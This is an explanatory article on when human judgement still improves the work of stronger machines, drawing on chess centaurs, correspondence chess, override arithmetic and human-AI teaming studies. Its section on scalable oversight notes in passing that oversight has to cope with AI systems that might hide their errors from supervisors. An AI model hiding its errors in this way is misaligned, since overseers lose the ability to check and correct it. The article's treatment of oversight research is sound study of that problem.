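# Where human intuition still adds value after AI dominates a scientific domain

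## What does it mean for human intuition to add value beside a stronger machine?

Computer programs now outperform the best people at a growing number of intellectual tasks. Chess became the first famous case when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's chess engines (programs that evaluate positions and choose moves) are far stronger. People kept working in the fields that machines came to dominate, and the record of their contributions allows an empirical answer to a question that people usually argue from principle: once a machine is better at a task, does human judgement still improve the result, and in which part of the task?

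Five fields have records detailed enough to be useful. Chess has the longest record, because players began competing with engines as their partners in 1998. Go is an East Asian board game in which two players surround territory with stones. It allows so many continuations that strong players have always relied on a feel for shape. In Foldit, an online game, members of the public fold a model of a protein by hand and receive a score for the result. Players of Eterna, another online game, design RNA molecules by choosing a sequence of chemical letters that should fold into a given shape. Mathematics is the newest addition. AI systems now find proofs, some of them formal, which means they are written so that a program such as Lean can check every step.

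### Intuition as recognition

Psychologists who study expertise use "intuition" to mean fast judgement that comes from recognising patterns learned through long practice, without step-by-step calculation. Much of their evidence comes from chess. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) describes sessions that de Groot held between 1938 and 1943, in which players thought aloud while choosing a move in an unfamiliar position from a real game. The subjects included two world champions and much weaker players. The masters chose better moves but, contrary to de Groot's expectation, did not calculate further ahead. He concluded that a master sees more in a position, "especially the more important things".

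In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed a master, a strong club player and a beginner positions with about 25 pieces for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild each one from memory. On average the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. A generally better memory would have helped with random positions too, so Chase and Simon inferred that a master remembers a board as a few familiar groups of several pieces, or chunks.

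One person at each level was weak evidence for a result that textbooks went on to repeat, and later work corrected it. The correction uses the Elo rating, a measure of playing strength that chess organisations compute from players' results against other rated players. The difference D between two ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score per game, 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a player with a 400-point lead should average about 0.91 points per game, where a win is worth one point. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, compared 13 experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest on random boards in 12 of them. The advantage is small. Players recalled roughly one extra piece on random boards for every 400 Elo points, compared with five on positions from real games. This fits the theory, since a player who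 knows more patterns will more often find one by chance on a random board.

Skill involves more than recognition. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues had 30 people play a four-in-a-row game over five sessions and fitted a model of planning to their moves. The players gained about 90 Elo points. In the model, looking further ahead accounts for 36 of those points and overlooking less accounts for 46, while better evaluation of positions accounts for none. Five sessions are too few to build the store of patterns that a master acquires over a decade, so the experiment doesn't refute de Groot's finding about masters. It does mean that part of an expert's contribution is careful calculation, which a machine can usually do better.

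### When intuition deserves trust

Herbert Simon later summarized the theory: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both endorse this view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting intuitive errors, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good snap decisions. They expected to disagree about when a professional's intuition deserves trust, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback.

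A commander who has attended many fires can learn the signs that a burning building is about to collapse. Share prices offer no comparable public signs, because traders would already have acted on them. Feedback can also mislead, as in a case that Kahneman and Klein retell. An early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so spread the disease he was predicting.

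People feel confident when the information they have is consistent, whatever its quality. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's training, and giving little weight to how sure the person feels. They add that expertise is usually patchy, or "fractionated". For example, an auditor who is good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud.

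Chess meets both conditions about as well as any human activity does. A master's intuition is therefore trustworthy, but that doesn't make it better than an engine's choice, because programs also need regular rules and clear results to play well. Kahneman and Klein point out that experienced clinicians can be better than novices and still worse than a simple statistical formula. In their account, algorithms clearly beat people in very noisy environments, where people are inconsistent, and in highly predictable ones, where people's attention occasionally lapses and they make serious mistakes. But algorithms need, among other things, a reliable and measurable criterion of success, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. The programs Kahneman and Klein had in mind in 2009 were much simpler than today's, but these requirements still suggest looking for a human contribution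 in cases where the criterion is wrong or the new case is unlike the old ones.

### What "superhuman" claims

A system is superhuman at a task when it does better than the best people on a stated measure, which is usually an average. An engine's Elo rating, for example, summarises many games and doesn't show how well the engine plays in any particular kind of position. If a program scores 99 points in every 100 games against a group of human players, its rating is about 800 points above theirs. That rating would be the same whether the program lost the remaining point through scattered bad luck or through a single type of position that turns up once in 100 games and that it loses every time.

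The two programs perform differently once an opponent can choose the position. Someone who knows how to reach the type of position the second program loses will beat it repeatedly, although its average against everyone else is unchanged. Worst-case performance is performance on the least favourable case, and a blind spot is a class of cases on which a generally strong system reliably fails. A system with a superhuman average can still have poor worst-case performance, have blind spots, or do badly at neighbouring tasks. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of recent chess research, note that a program can select a strong move without making a plan, and that a fluent explanation of the move may be wrong.

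### Augmentation and synergy

Popular accounts of people working with machines often report that a person did better with the machine than without it. When the machine is the stronger of the two, this is a weak finding, since the person could have copied its answers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, therefore separate two quantities, and Ciancarini and Pareschi give the formulas. Let P(X) be the performance of X on a chosen measure, with H for the human, A for the machine and H+A for the two together:

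augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation is the gain of a person and machine working together over the person alone, while synergy is their gain over whichever of the two is better alone. If the person scores 70, the machine 95 and the pair 90, augmentation is 90 − 70 = +20 and synergy is 90 − 95 = −5. The machine helps the person, but anyone who only wants right answers would do better to use the machine alone.

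Suppose the scores count right answers out of 100 and the person has the final say. The machine alone gets 95 right, so the person can correct at most five answers but could spoil any of the other 95. A person who corrects two and spoils seven lowers the score from 95 to 90, losing those five points. Perfect judgement about when to override the machine (to replace its choice with another) would have produced a synergy of at most +5. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe human intervention in this situation as an "asymmetric error channel", meaning that as the machine improves, the person has fewer chances to help but can still do harm.

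In real experiments, adding a human to an AI sometimes improves the results and sometimes makes them worse. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

| Case | Person | Machine | Pair | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
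| Worked example | 70 | 95 | 90 | +20 | −5 |
| Fake hotel reviews, % correct | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Bird pictures, % correct | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

On the bird task, people did better than the machine, so augmentation and synergy both compare the pair with people alone. On the review task, the pair did better than people alone but worse than the machine alone, so a study that left out the machine's own score would have reported a success. The review result is closer to the usual pattern, since the average pair in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues showed augmentation without synergy.

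Augmentation is still the right measure when a law or safety rule requires a person to make the decision, because the machine can't be used alone. It is also the right measure when the aim is to teach people something, since a score for the machine alone may not make sense. But most people who hope humans will keep adding value to a stronger machine are hoping for synergy.

### The jobs a person might keep

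Both formulas treat a task as one thing with one score. Scientific work is made up of several jobs, and a machine may overtake people at one of them long before it overtakes them at another. At least six are worth keeping apart:

- Choosing the problem: deciding which theorem is worth proving or which molecule is worth designing.
- Proposing a solution: coming up with a candidate move, fold, sequence or line of proof.
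- Choosing between solutions: picking one candidate from several, as a chess player must when two engines disagree.
- Finding errors: noticing that an answer is wrong, or that a case is of a kind the machine handles badly.
- Judging whether the score measures the real goal: players and programs maximise a scoring function, a computable stand-in for what people actually want, and a protein model with an excellent score may still have the wrong shape.
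- Explaining the result, so that other people can understand it and build on it.

Researchers have studied these jobs unevenly. Of the 84 groups of chess studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped, 63 dealt with selecting a move or plan, 12 with generating candidates and nine with explanation. Evidence that people no longer help to select moves therefore shows little about whether they help with the other jobs. Ciancarini and Pareschi suggest that the value people add can shift towards setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions as machines improve. They base this mainly on the history of chess played with engines, so for the other fields it is a hypothesis to test.

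Intuition suits some of these jobs better than others. De Groot's masters excelled at proposing moves worth examining. Kahneman and Klein count noticing that a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise, and this skill helps with finding errors. Judging a scoring function and choosing a research problem are harder to learn by practice because feedback is slow. A laboratory may need months to show that a well-scored answer is false, and a choice of problem can take years to prove good or bad. By the two conditions, a scientist's hunch about which problems matter deserves less trust than a master's hunch about a move, even if no machine competes with the scientist. If someone notices that the score is the wrong one, a P computed from that score will not measure the contribution.

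### Scalable oversight

People also work beside AI systems by supervising them, and the system may be more capable than its supervisor. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when its risks require it. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard definitions of it: using limited amounts of human oversight effectively in training (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) and supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that ordinary review fails when a system works faster than its reviewer can read or outside the reviewer's expertise. Most proposed remedies give the person an easier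 job than checking the whole answer, such as judging a debate between two AI systems or checking reasoning one step at a time.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) repeats a complaint by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price that relying on humans to monitor systems designed to improve on human performance is a tautological challenge. The five fields help assess that complaint because people in them have made many attempts to correct, select or check the work of stronger machines, often with a game result, a laboratory test or a proof checker to show who was right. A supervisor who does more harm than good to the machine's work has negative synergy, even if the machine has improved his own performance. He may still be worth having if he prevents a rare disaster while lowering average performance only slightly, so worst-case performance matters as much to oversight as the average does.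 The comparison is limited because chess engines do not try to mislead their partners, whereas oversight also has to work on AI systems that might hide their errors. A checking method that fails even with a chess engine is unlikely to do better with such a system, but success in chess, which is an easier test, does not show that the method would work there.

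## How long did teams of humans and computers beat computers alone at chess?

In chess, a centaur is a team of one or more people and one or more programs in which the people choose the moves. From 2005 to 2008, the best centaurs finished ahead of programs playing alone in a series of large tournaments open to both. Programs have improved enormously since then. People still work with them in correspondence chess, but so many games now end in draws that we can't tell from the results whether the people help.

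### Advanced Chess and freestyle chess

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov tried pairing players with computers in a match in León, Spain. He recalled in the *New York Review of Books* in 2010 that he thought people and computers had opposite strengths and wondered what would happen if they played as partners. In this format, which he called Advanced Chess, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each had a PC running a chess program of his choice, and both could consult a database of a few million games. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought this was because the programs protected both players from tactical blunders, so his superior calculation no longer counted.

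Two short matches prove little about either player. No computer played alone in León, so the match couldn't show whether a human and a computer together play better than a computer alone. But it was an early hint that a computer can reduce the differences between the people who use it.

Freestyle chess, which followed in 2005, had looser rules. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, explains in *The concept and history of Freestyle Chess* (2008) that players could take help from any computer or person, whereas Advanced Chess limited the use of computers and barred help from other people. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight Freestyle events, the PAL/CSS tournaments, on an internet chess server. Grandmasters with several computers played against amateurs and against computers running without human help, so the events were a rough test of whether humans and computers played better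 together than computers did alone.

Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, entered the first event in two versions, with 16 and 32 processors. Both went out before the quarter-finals, according to *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) by ChessBase, the company that runs the server. Dieb Fritz, a computer playing without human help, got further, but a grandmaster with a less powerful computer then outclassed it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

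The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers and entered under the name ZackS. Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen just under 1400. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives the score of the final as 2.5–1.5 against Vladimir Dobrov, a Russian grandmaster who had computers and a colleague rated above 2600. Without computers, a player rated 1685 could expect about one point in 200 games against a 2600-rated opponent. Many spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping the pair, which he denied.

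Kasparov concluded that the way people worked with their machines could matter more than chess talent or computing power. In his view, weak players with a good process had beaten both strong computers alone and strong players with a worse process. He later told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that some people call this "Kasparov's Law" and that he was sure it was valid in "all fields of human-machine cooperation".

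One tournament with a four-game final is weak evidence for that rule. The rule also risks being circular, because if winning is the only sign of a better process, no result could count against it. ChessBase reported at the time that Cramton qualified under another name for the final of the last PAL/CSS event in 2008, which is some evidence that the win wasn't just luck. But strong players with deep knowledge of engines won too. Vasik Rajlich, who programmed Rybka, one of the best engines of the period, won the third event, and won the sixth with his wife Iweta, an international master.

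The sixth event, in June 2007, also shows how close the contest had become. A 32-processor computer named Mission Control, playing on its own, came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It came sixth in the ten-player final a week later (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). An unaided computer could therefore already finish ahead of the typical human-computer team, though the best teams still finished ahead of it.

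### What the human partners did

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually began with three or fewer candidate moves, drawn either from their experience of similar positions or from agreement among the engines. Each of them then explored different lines. When one found a strong continuation, they studied it together and compared the engines' evaluations, mainly those of Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They knew from long use how each engine evaluated certain types of position. Because an engine searches only to a limited depth and can miss a consequence just beyond it, they also tried to look further ahead than the engines did.

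Cramton and Stephen were in effect choosing where to use computing time. An engine left alone divides its search by its own rules, but they could pick a line that looked promising and make a computer search it deeply. This took time, and they named extremely complex positions as their main weakness because they often couldn't resolve them before they had to move.

The pair did much of their work before the game. Stephen had tested one line of the Sicilian Defence in hundreds of games on the server. They aimed for that line in the third game of the final and chose the most common move order so that Dobrov would follow the main line without stopping to think. When his replies slowed down, they inferred that he had reached the end of his preparation. On move 16 they played a pawn advance that Stephen had found in a correspondence game several months earlier. By then they had two more minutes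 on their clock than when the game began.

They also overrode the engines on move 23. Almost every engine rated a quiet pawn move best, but the pair moved their queen first, to drive Vladimir Dobrov's queen to a worse square, and made the pawn move a turn later. They won the game, but that doesn't show that the override helped, because nobody knows how the game would have gone with the engines' choice. Their opening preparation is easier to credit, because the two amateurs considered what Dobrov usually plays, which an engine doesn't factor in when it searches for the best move.

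### How good were the moves?

Tournament results rest on few games, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, examined the moves. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he used a newly released engine, Stockfish 4, to analyze all the PAL/CSS games and a large collection of games between computers. His main comparison covers 2005 to 2008 and includes 850 centaur performances, each of at least 100 moves, and 849 by computers alone. If the two groups were equally good, each should fill about half of the top places in any ranking.

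The first measure was how often a player chose the same move as Stockfish. Centaurs took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. The second was average error, meaning how much value a player's moves lost according to Stockfish's evaluation. Regan calculated it both in raw form and adjusted for lopsided positions, where players tend to make larger errors. Centaurs did slightly worse than computers alone on both versions.

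The two measures can disagree because a player who picks Stockfish's second choice, when it is almost as good as the first, lowers the agreement rate but adds almost nothing to the average error. Average error is therefore closer to what people mean by playing well. The centaurs' high agreement may partly reflect how they worked. A team that compares several engines will often settle on a move that most of them choose, and a later engine will probably choose it too. Regan's earlier version of the study had a more direct form of this problem, because it evaluated moves with Rybka 3 and many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka. He switched to Stockfish because only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed during the tournaments.

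Other details favour the centaurs. The low error figures for computers came mainly from the CEGT test matches between engines, where each side had two hours for the first 40 moves. Freestyle players had only 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move. Regan also ran a wider comparison that included computers from the five years after the last PAL/CSS event. Centaurs still led in agreement with Stockfish, and their share of the top places for low error moved closer to their share of the data, even though their software was up to eight years older than their rivals'.

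Stockfish evaluated the moves imperfectly because it rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move that the players had considered for longer. Regan argues that it can still compare groups, just as a net can compare the density of particles in two bodies of water even if most particles slip through. If he is right, centaurs and computers of the period made moves of roughly equal average quality. That is compatible with the tournament record, since a few outstanding teams can win events without raising the average much.

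### Was it chess skill?

If running a good process is a separate skill from playing chess, the best chess players may not make the best centaurs. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary tournaments, centaur tournaments and engine tournaments, where programs play by themselves after people select, tune and manage them. Ordinary chess ability predicted success in ordinary tournaments but not in the other two. Players still differed persistently in how well they did with engines, and the skill behind those differences was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess ability.

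This supports part of Kasparov's claim about process and counts against the idea that a centaur needs a master's trained intuition. The negative relation is harder to interpret. Weak chess players probably have little reason to enter a centaur tournament unless they are unusually good with engines, while grandmasters may enter on the strength of their chess. This alone could make chess skill and engine skill negatively correlated among entrants, even if chess skill does no harm.

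Krakowski and his colleagues were explaining why some competitors do better than others, not whether teams of humans and computers outperform computers alone. Some teams may manage engines much better than others without any of them outperforming a well-run engine. Even in engine tournaments, the computer isn't entirely alone, because someone has chosen the program, its settings and its hardware before the first move.

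### Correspondence chess and its draws

Players in a freestyle game had an hour or two to think, while correspondence players have months. The *World Championship 29 Final* of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), for example, allowed 50 days for every ten moves. The federation's current rules, ICCF (2026), require every rated event to permit computers. Correspondence chess is therefore centaur chess with much more time to think, which gives people ample opportunity to improve on an engine's analysis if they still can.

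Winning margins in the world correspondence championship have shrunk as engines improved. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. Marjan Šemrl won the 24th, which ended in 2011, with six wins and no losses. Jon Edwards became the 32nd champion in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws.

*USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) reproduces the crosstable of that final, in which 17 of the 136 games were decisive. The player who came last lost 13 of them. In an online discussion, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*, one commenter ran a couple of those losses through Stockfish and found that the final positions were even, so bad moves may not have been the cause. Only four of the 120 games among the other 16 players had a winner. Four players tied for first place on nine points, and Edwards took the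 title by a quarter of a point on the tie-break. In a later paper, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he adds that one of his two wins came from a clerical error.

All of the first 55 games to finish in the next final were draws. The forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, begun by Uski (2023), records this in late November 2023 and nine wins a month later. The wins appeared after one of the players, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died on 7 December. Ten players shared the title when the event ended in 2025. Since January 2026, the federation's rules normally send a dead player's unfinished games to adjudicators, who judge the positions, so a player's death should now lead to few decisive games.

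Much weaker players now draw too. The ICCF recorded one preliminary group, finished in 2025, in which six players rated from 1938 to 2410 drew every game against one another. The rating formula predicts that the strongest would score about 94% against the weakest.

### What Edwards says he added

Edwards rejects the idea that his computers simply won the title for him, saying that his new opening moves and long-term plans were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". His best example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Edwards prepared a bishop move on move 12 that appears to lose a piece, and engines still rejected it after days of analysis. When he entered the position from four moves later and made the engine examine a bishop sacrifice, it confirmed that White was winning.

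Edwards had written a book about that type of sacrifice. His account closely fits the theory of intuition as recognition, because a person who knew many examples saw a familiar pattern and proposed a move, and the engine then did the calculation. The account is good evidence that a person could still find a winning idea that engines of the time missed. It doesn't show how often this happened, because Edwards chose the game to make his point.

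The Lobanov game is also old by the standards of chess software. In his paper, Edwards writes that it was played before neural-network engines, which judge positions with a network trained on large numbers of examples. He writes that these engines changed everything, and that the main hope left for humans may be slow manoeuvring in positions with fixed pawns, where a small advantage might grow over dozens of moves.

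Edwards tried this in the world championship final against Sergey Osipov. For long stretches his engines gave more than ten moves the same evaluation, even after running for five days or more on a single move. Edwards followed a plan of his own to make Osipov push a pawn. He needed 37 moves to achieve the second stage of the plan. The next stage would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. So he changed course, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

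When engines give several moves the same score, Edwards thinks human planning can help choose between them. He may be right, but an engine may also score ten moves equally because all ten lead to a draw against good defence, in which case we would expect the result of the Osipov game. Equipment also affects results. Edwards runs two servers that together evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, and he attributes the poor results of Russian players in a recent team event mainly to sanctions that cut them off from powerful computers.

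### Why draws hide the answer

Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of draws in many correspondence tournaments at about 98%. This doesn't prove that the human players have become irrelevant, though people often take it that way. Draws would be this common if engines never lost and their owners only copied out the moves, but also if people still improved the analysis and chess left the defender so much room that slightly better moves rarely won. Every serious competitor is a human-computer team, so if all the humans prevent the same number of engine errors, their contributions cancel out and don't show in the results.

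A small advantage from adding a human is hard to detect because so many games are drawn. Suppose a team of a human and an engine plays 1,000 games against the same engine alone, winning 15, losing five and drawing 980. The team has won three times as often as it has lost, but its score is 505 out of 1,000, equivalent to a lead of three or four Elo points. To have a good chance of telling that advantage from luck, an experimenter would need around 30 decisive games, and so about 1,500 games in all, compared with the 136 in a world championship final.

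In the preliminary group of 2025, six players with very different ratings all drew with one another, which suggests that differences in individual skill matter very little at this level. What they have in common could still matter, for example if all six knew enough to restart an engine's analysis when it had settled too early on one move.

Correspondence players are now trying to get more information out of each draw. To test a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist, Nickel organised a tournament that began on 15 November 2025. A win counts 5–0, a draw in which one side finishes with more material counts 3–1, and an even draw counts 2–2. The 13 players, ten of them correspondence grandmasters, meet in 78 games, and the new points are used only to break ties. One reader of Nickel's article objected that extra material doesn't always mean a better position, and that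 players will stop making sacrifices.

Rutar's system could separate players who now finish tied. It might also give people a new way to contribute for a while, since the standard engines are built to win or draw, not to seek draws with an extra pawn, though programmers could presumably adapt them. But even a very fine scoring scale would only compare centaurs with other centaurs unless someone also entered an engine that played alone.

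### Is there a date for the end of centaur chess?

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten the engine Stockfish. The match involved no teams of humans and computers, so it couldn't show that a person had stopped being useful to either engine, although 2017 is a popular choice for the year when such teams stopped beating computers alone. In the same year Edwards beat Lobanov with a move that engines rejected.

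An earlier date also has problems. Centaurs had not started losing the PAL/CSS series when it ended in 2008. In the sixth event, the unaided computer that led the qualifying stage finished behind five rivals in the final. The evidence fits a gradual decline better than a single date. By 2007, only the best teams had a clear lead over a strong computer, and according to Edwards, chances to out-think an engine became scarce in about the two years before his 2023 paper.

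None of this evidence shows whether a person can still improve on a current engine. The PAL/CSS games are from 2008 or earlier, the newest engines in Regan's study are from 2013, and the correspondence finals have no unaided engine for comparison. None of them is a controlled test, which would give both sides the same engine, hardware and thinking time but only one side a human partner. Games would start from slightly unbalanced positions to reduce draws, with each side playing both colours. Simulations that put a program in the person's place can control these conditions, but they leave out the preparation and steering that Cramton, Stephen and Edwards describe.

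Edwards has in effect proposed an easier experiment by challenging people who believe they could draw with top correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop to prove it. If an unaided engine lost several games in a strong event, the other entrants would clearly be adding something, though better hardware might account for part of their advantage. If it drew every game, the human partners would no longer be needed to avoid defeat, and any remaining advantage would have to come from the very few games that somebody wins.

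## When can a weaker partner improve a stronger one?

A person who is worse than a machine overall can still improve its results, but only if they are right about some of the cases the machine gets wrong and can tell which cases those are. Correspondence chess can't measure either ability, because nobody enters an engine on its own for comparison. Other researchers have scored the person, the machine and the pair separately, and most have found that people struggle to tell when they are right and the machine is wrong.

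### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a task offers two options, one of them right, and the person sees the machine's choice before deciding. Every override is then either a correction or a new mistake, because when one option is wrong the other must be right. The team's accuracy T is

T = A + c − w

where A is the machine's accuracy, c is the share of all cases in which the person correctly overrides the machine, and w is the share in which the person wrongly overrides it. The person's own accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. A weak partner who overrides rarely and well will improve the team, and a strong one who overrides at the wrong moments will harm it.

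Suppose a machine is right on 95 of 100 cases and a person is right on 70, including three of the machine's five errors. The machine also gets the person's other 67 cases right, which leaves 28 where only the machine is right. The two therefore disagree on 31 cases, and the person is right in three of them. The score stays at 95 if the person never overrides the machine and falls to 95 + 3 − 28 = 70 if they always do. Choosing the right answer in every disagreement would raise it to 98.

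Disagreeing with the machine is therefore a poor reason to override it, since in this example the person is wrong about nine times out of ten when they disagree. The person also needs a sign that appears much more often when the machine is wrong. If the person overrides a share h of the machine's three errors and a share f of its 28 correct answers, the team gains 3h − 28f correct answers, which is positive only if h is more than 9.3 times as large as f. Someone who corrects two of the three errors gains nothing overall if they also override two of the 28 correct answers. Given Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence, feeling sure is unlikely to be selective enough.

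An oracle is an imaginary selector that picks the right answer whenever either partner has it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) show that an oracle's gain over the better partner equals the share of cases that only the person gets right or the share that only the machine gets right, whichever is smaller. In the example these shares are 3% and 28%, so choosing between the two answers can add at most three percentage points.

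### Broken legs

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the clearest case for overriding a statistical formula. The formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows him has just heard that he broke his leg. That person should ignore the formula, because they know a fact that it lacks and the effect of that fact is obvious. They don't need to be good at predicting cinema visits in general.

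People also come across many facts that a formula lacks but that hardly matter. A friend may know, for example, that the professor disliked last week's film. Someone who overrides the formula because of such facts, as if each were a broken leg, will probably introduce more errors than they correct.

A person who knows a fact the machine lacks loses that advantage once the machine can use the fact. A formula with no term for injuries can't use the news of a broken leg, and broken legs are too rare to provide much data for adding such a term. But a modern language model can take the injury into account as soon as it receives the doctor's note. The person may still have helped by noticing the injury and reporting it, but no longer has a reason to overrule the prediction.

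In chess both partners see the whole board, so any fact the stronger one lacks has to come from somewhere other than the board. In the 2005 freestyle final, for example, Cramton and Stephen knew which opening moves their opponent Dobrov usually played. When both partners have the same information, the weaker one can help only if the two make different mistakes.

### A chess team made of two programs

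*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) measured how much such differences could help a team by pairing chess programs. Maia, which learned by imitating human games, stood in for the human partner. It plays at a rating of about 1900, a strong amateur level. Its partner was Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. Neither program searched ahead. In the first experiment, Leela used a network weak enough to make it slightly worse than Maia.

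When both programs chose the same move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a selector picked one of the two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish that searched only one move deep, starting from 500 opening positions and playing both colours. The score is the number of wins plus half the draws, divided by the number of games.

| Player or team | Score |
|---|---|
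| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with a chess expert as selector | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team with a trained selector | 0.54 |
| Team with an oracle as selector | 0.80 |

Choosing at random produced a score between those of the two partners, so mixing their moves wasn't enough to help. The chess expert, a newer version of Stockfish, evaluated both moves and took the one it rated higher. This gave a clear gain over Maia alone, but making the expert much stronger barely increased that gain. The strongest version would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself, nearly twice its score when choosing between Maia's moves and Leela's. Anyone who had that expert would let it play, so the synergy here is a gain over the two partners, not over every program in the experiment.

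Shoresh and Loewenstein think the expert suffered from the "curse of knowledge". It evaluated each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game, so it could choose a move that needed an accurate follow-up neither partner would find. This problem arises only in tasks where one decision leads to another. If there were only one decision, whoever judged the two answers best would also be best at choosing between them.

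The trained selector started with no knowledge of chess. Its only input was the position, not the two proposed moves, and it learned from the results of games that continued with Maia's move or with Leela's. Shoresh and Loewenstein examined its network and found that it gave extra weight to pieces under attack, so it had learned some chess. They found no sign that it was predicting its partners' moves. It seems to have learned which partner to choose in which kind of position, much as Cramton and Stephen said they had learned the habits of their engines.

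It was hard to state a rule for when to choose each partner. In tests published in 1982, Kopec and Bratko found that programs were better at tactics and people were better at positional questions, particularly about pawns. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for similar patterns in 15 features, including pawn structure, the number of pieces and the freedom of the king. No single feature differed much between the positions where the selector chose Maia and those where it chose Leela. When they trained a selector that used only a weighted sum of the features, it chose the same partner every time.

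In the next three experiments, Maia stayed the same while Leela and the opponent became stronger. In the first, the expert and the trained selector both still improved on Leela alone. In the other two, where the gap between the partners was widest, neither did. The oracle still improved on Leela in those two, although it rarely chose Maia's move. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that a few important decisions accounted for most of Maia's value, which would explain why they are so hard for a selector to learn.

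The oracle gives a generous estimate of what Maia could contribute, because the oracle chose between two moves by playing the game forward from each against an exact copy of the opponent. No real partner could do that. Such an oracle would probably gain something from any second source of moves, since it can keep whichever move happens to turn out well. The score of 0.80 therefore doesn't prove that Maia helped because it resembled a human.

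No real people took part in these experiments. Maia predicts slightly more than half of human moves, and it can't prepare an opening or steer an engine's search as freestyle players did. The trained selector also had an advantage, because it was tested with the same two partners and against the same opponent as in training. The results are most relevant to a person whose only job is to choose between two finished answers. For that person, subject knowledge may help less than knowing when each partner tends to fail, and even that may not be enough when the partners are very unequal.

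### What happens with real people

In a meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To combine results on different scales, they expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, the pair did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but much better than people alone (g = 0.64).

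The average combines two opposite results. Pairs outperformed both the person and the AI working alone when the person was better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the stronger partner usually decided when people were better, and the weaker partner usually decided when the AI was better. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of being better at the task from the effect of making the final decision.

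The kind of task mattered too. Pairs lost performance when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed to gain when creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). Only 34 of the comparisons involved creation, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. In a creative task, each partner can do a different part of the work. In most of the decision experiments, both partners produced a complete answer and the person had to discard one. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 is too uncertain to show whether this works better.

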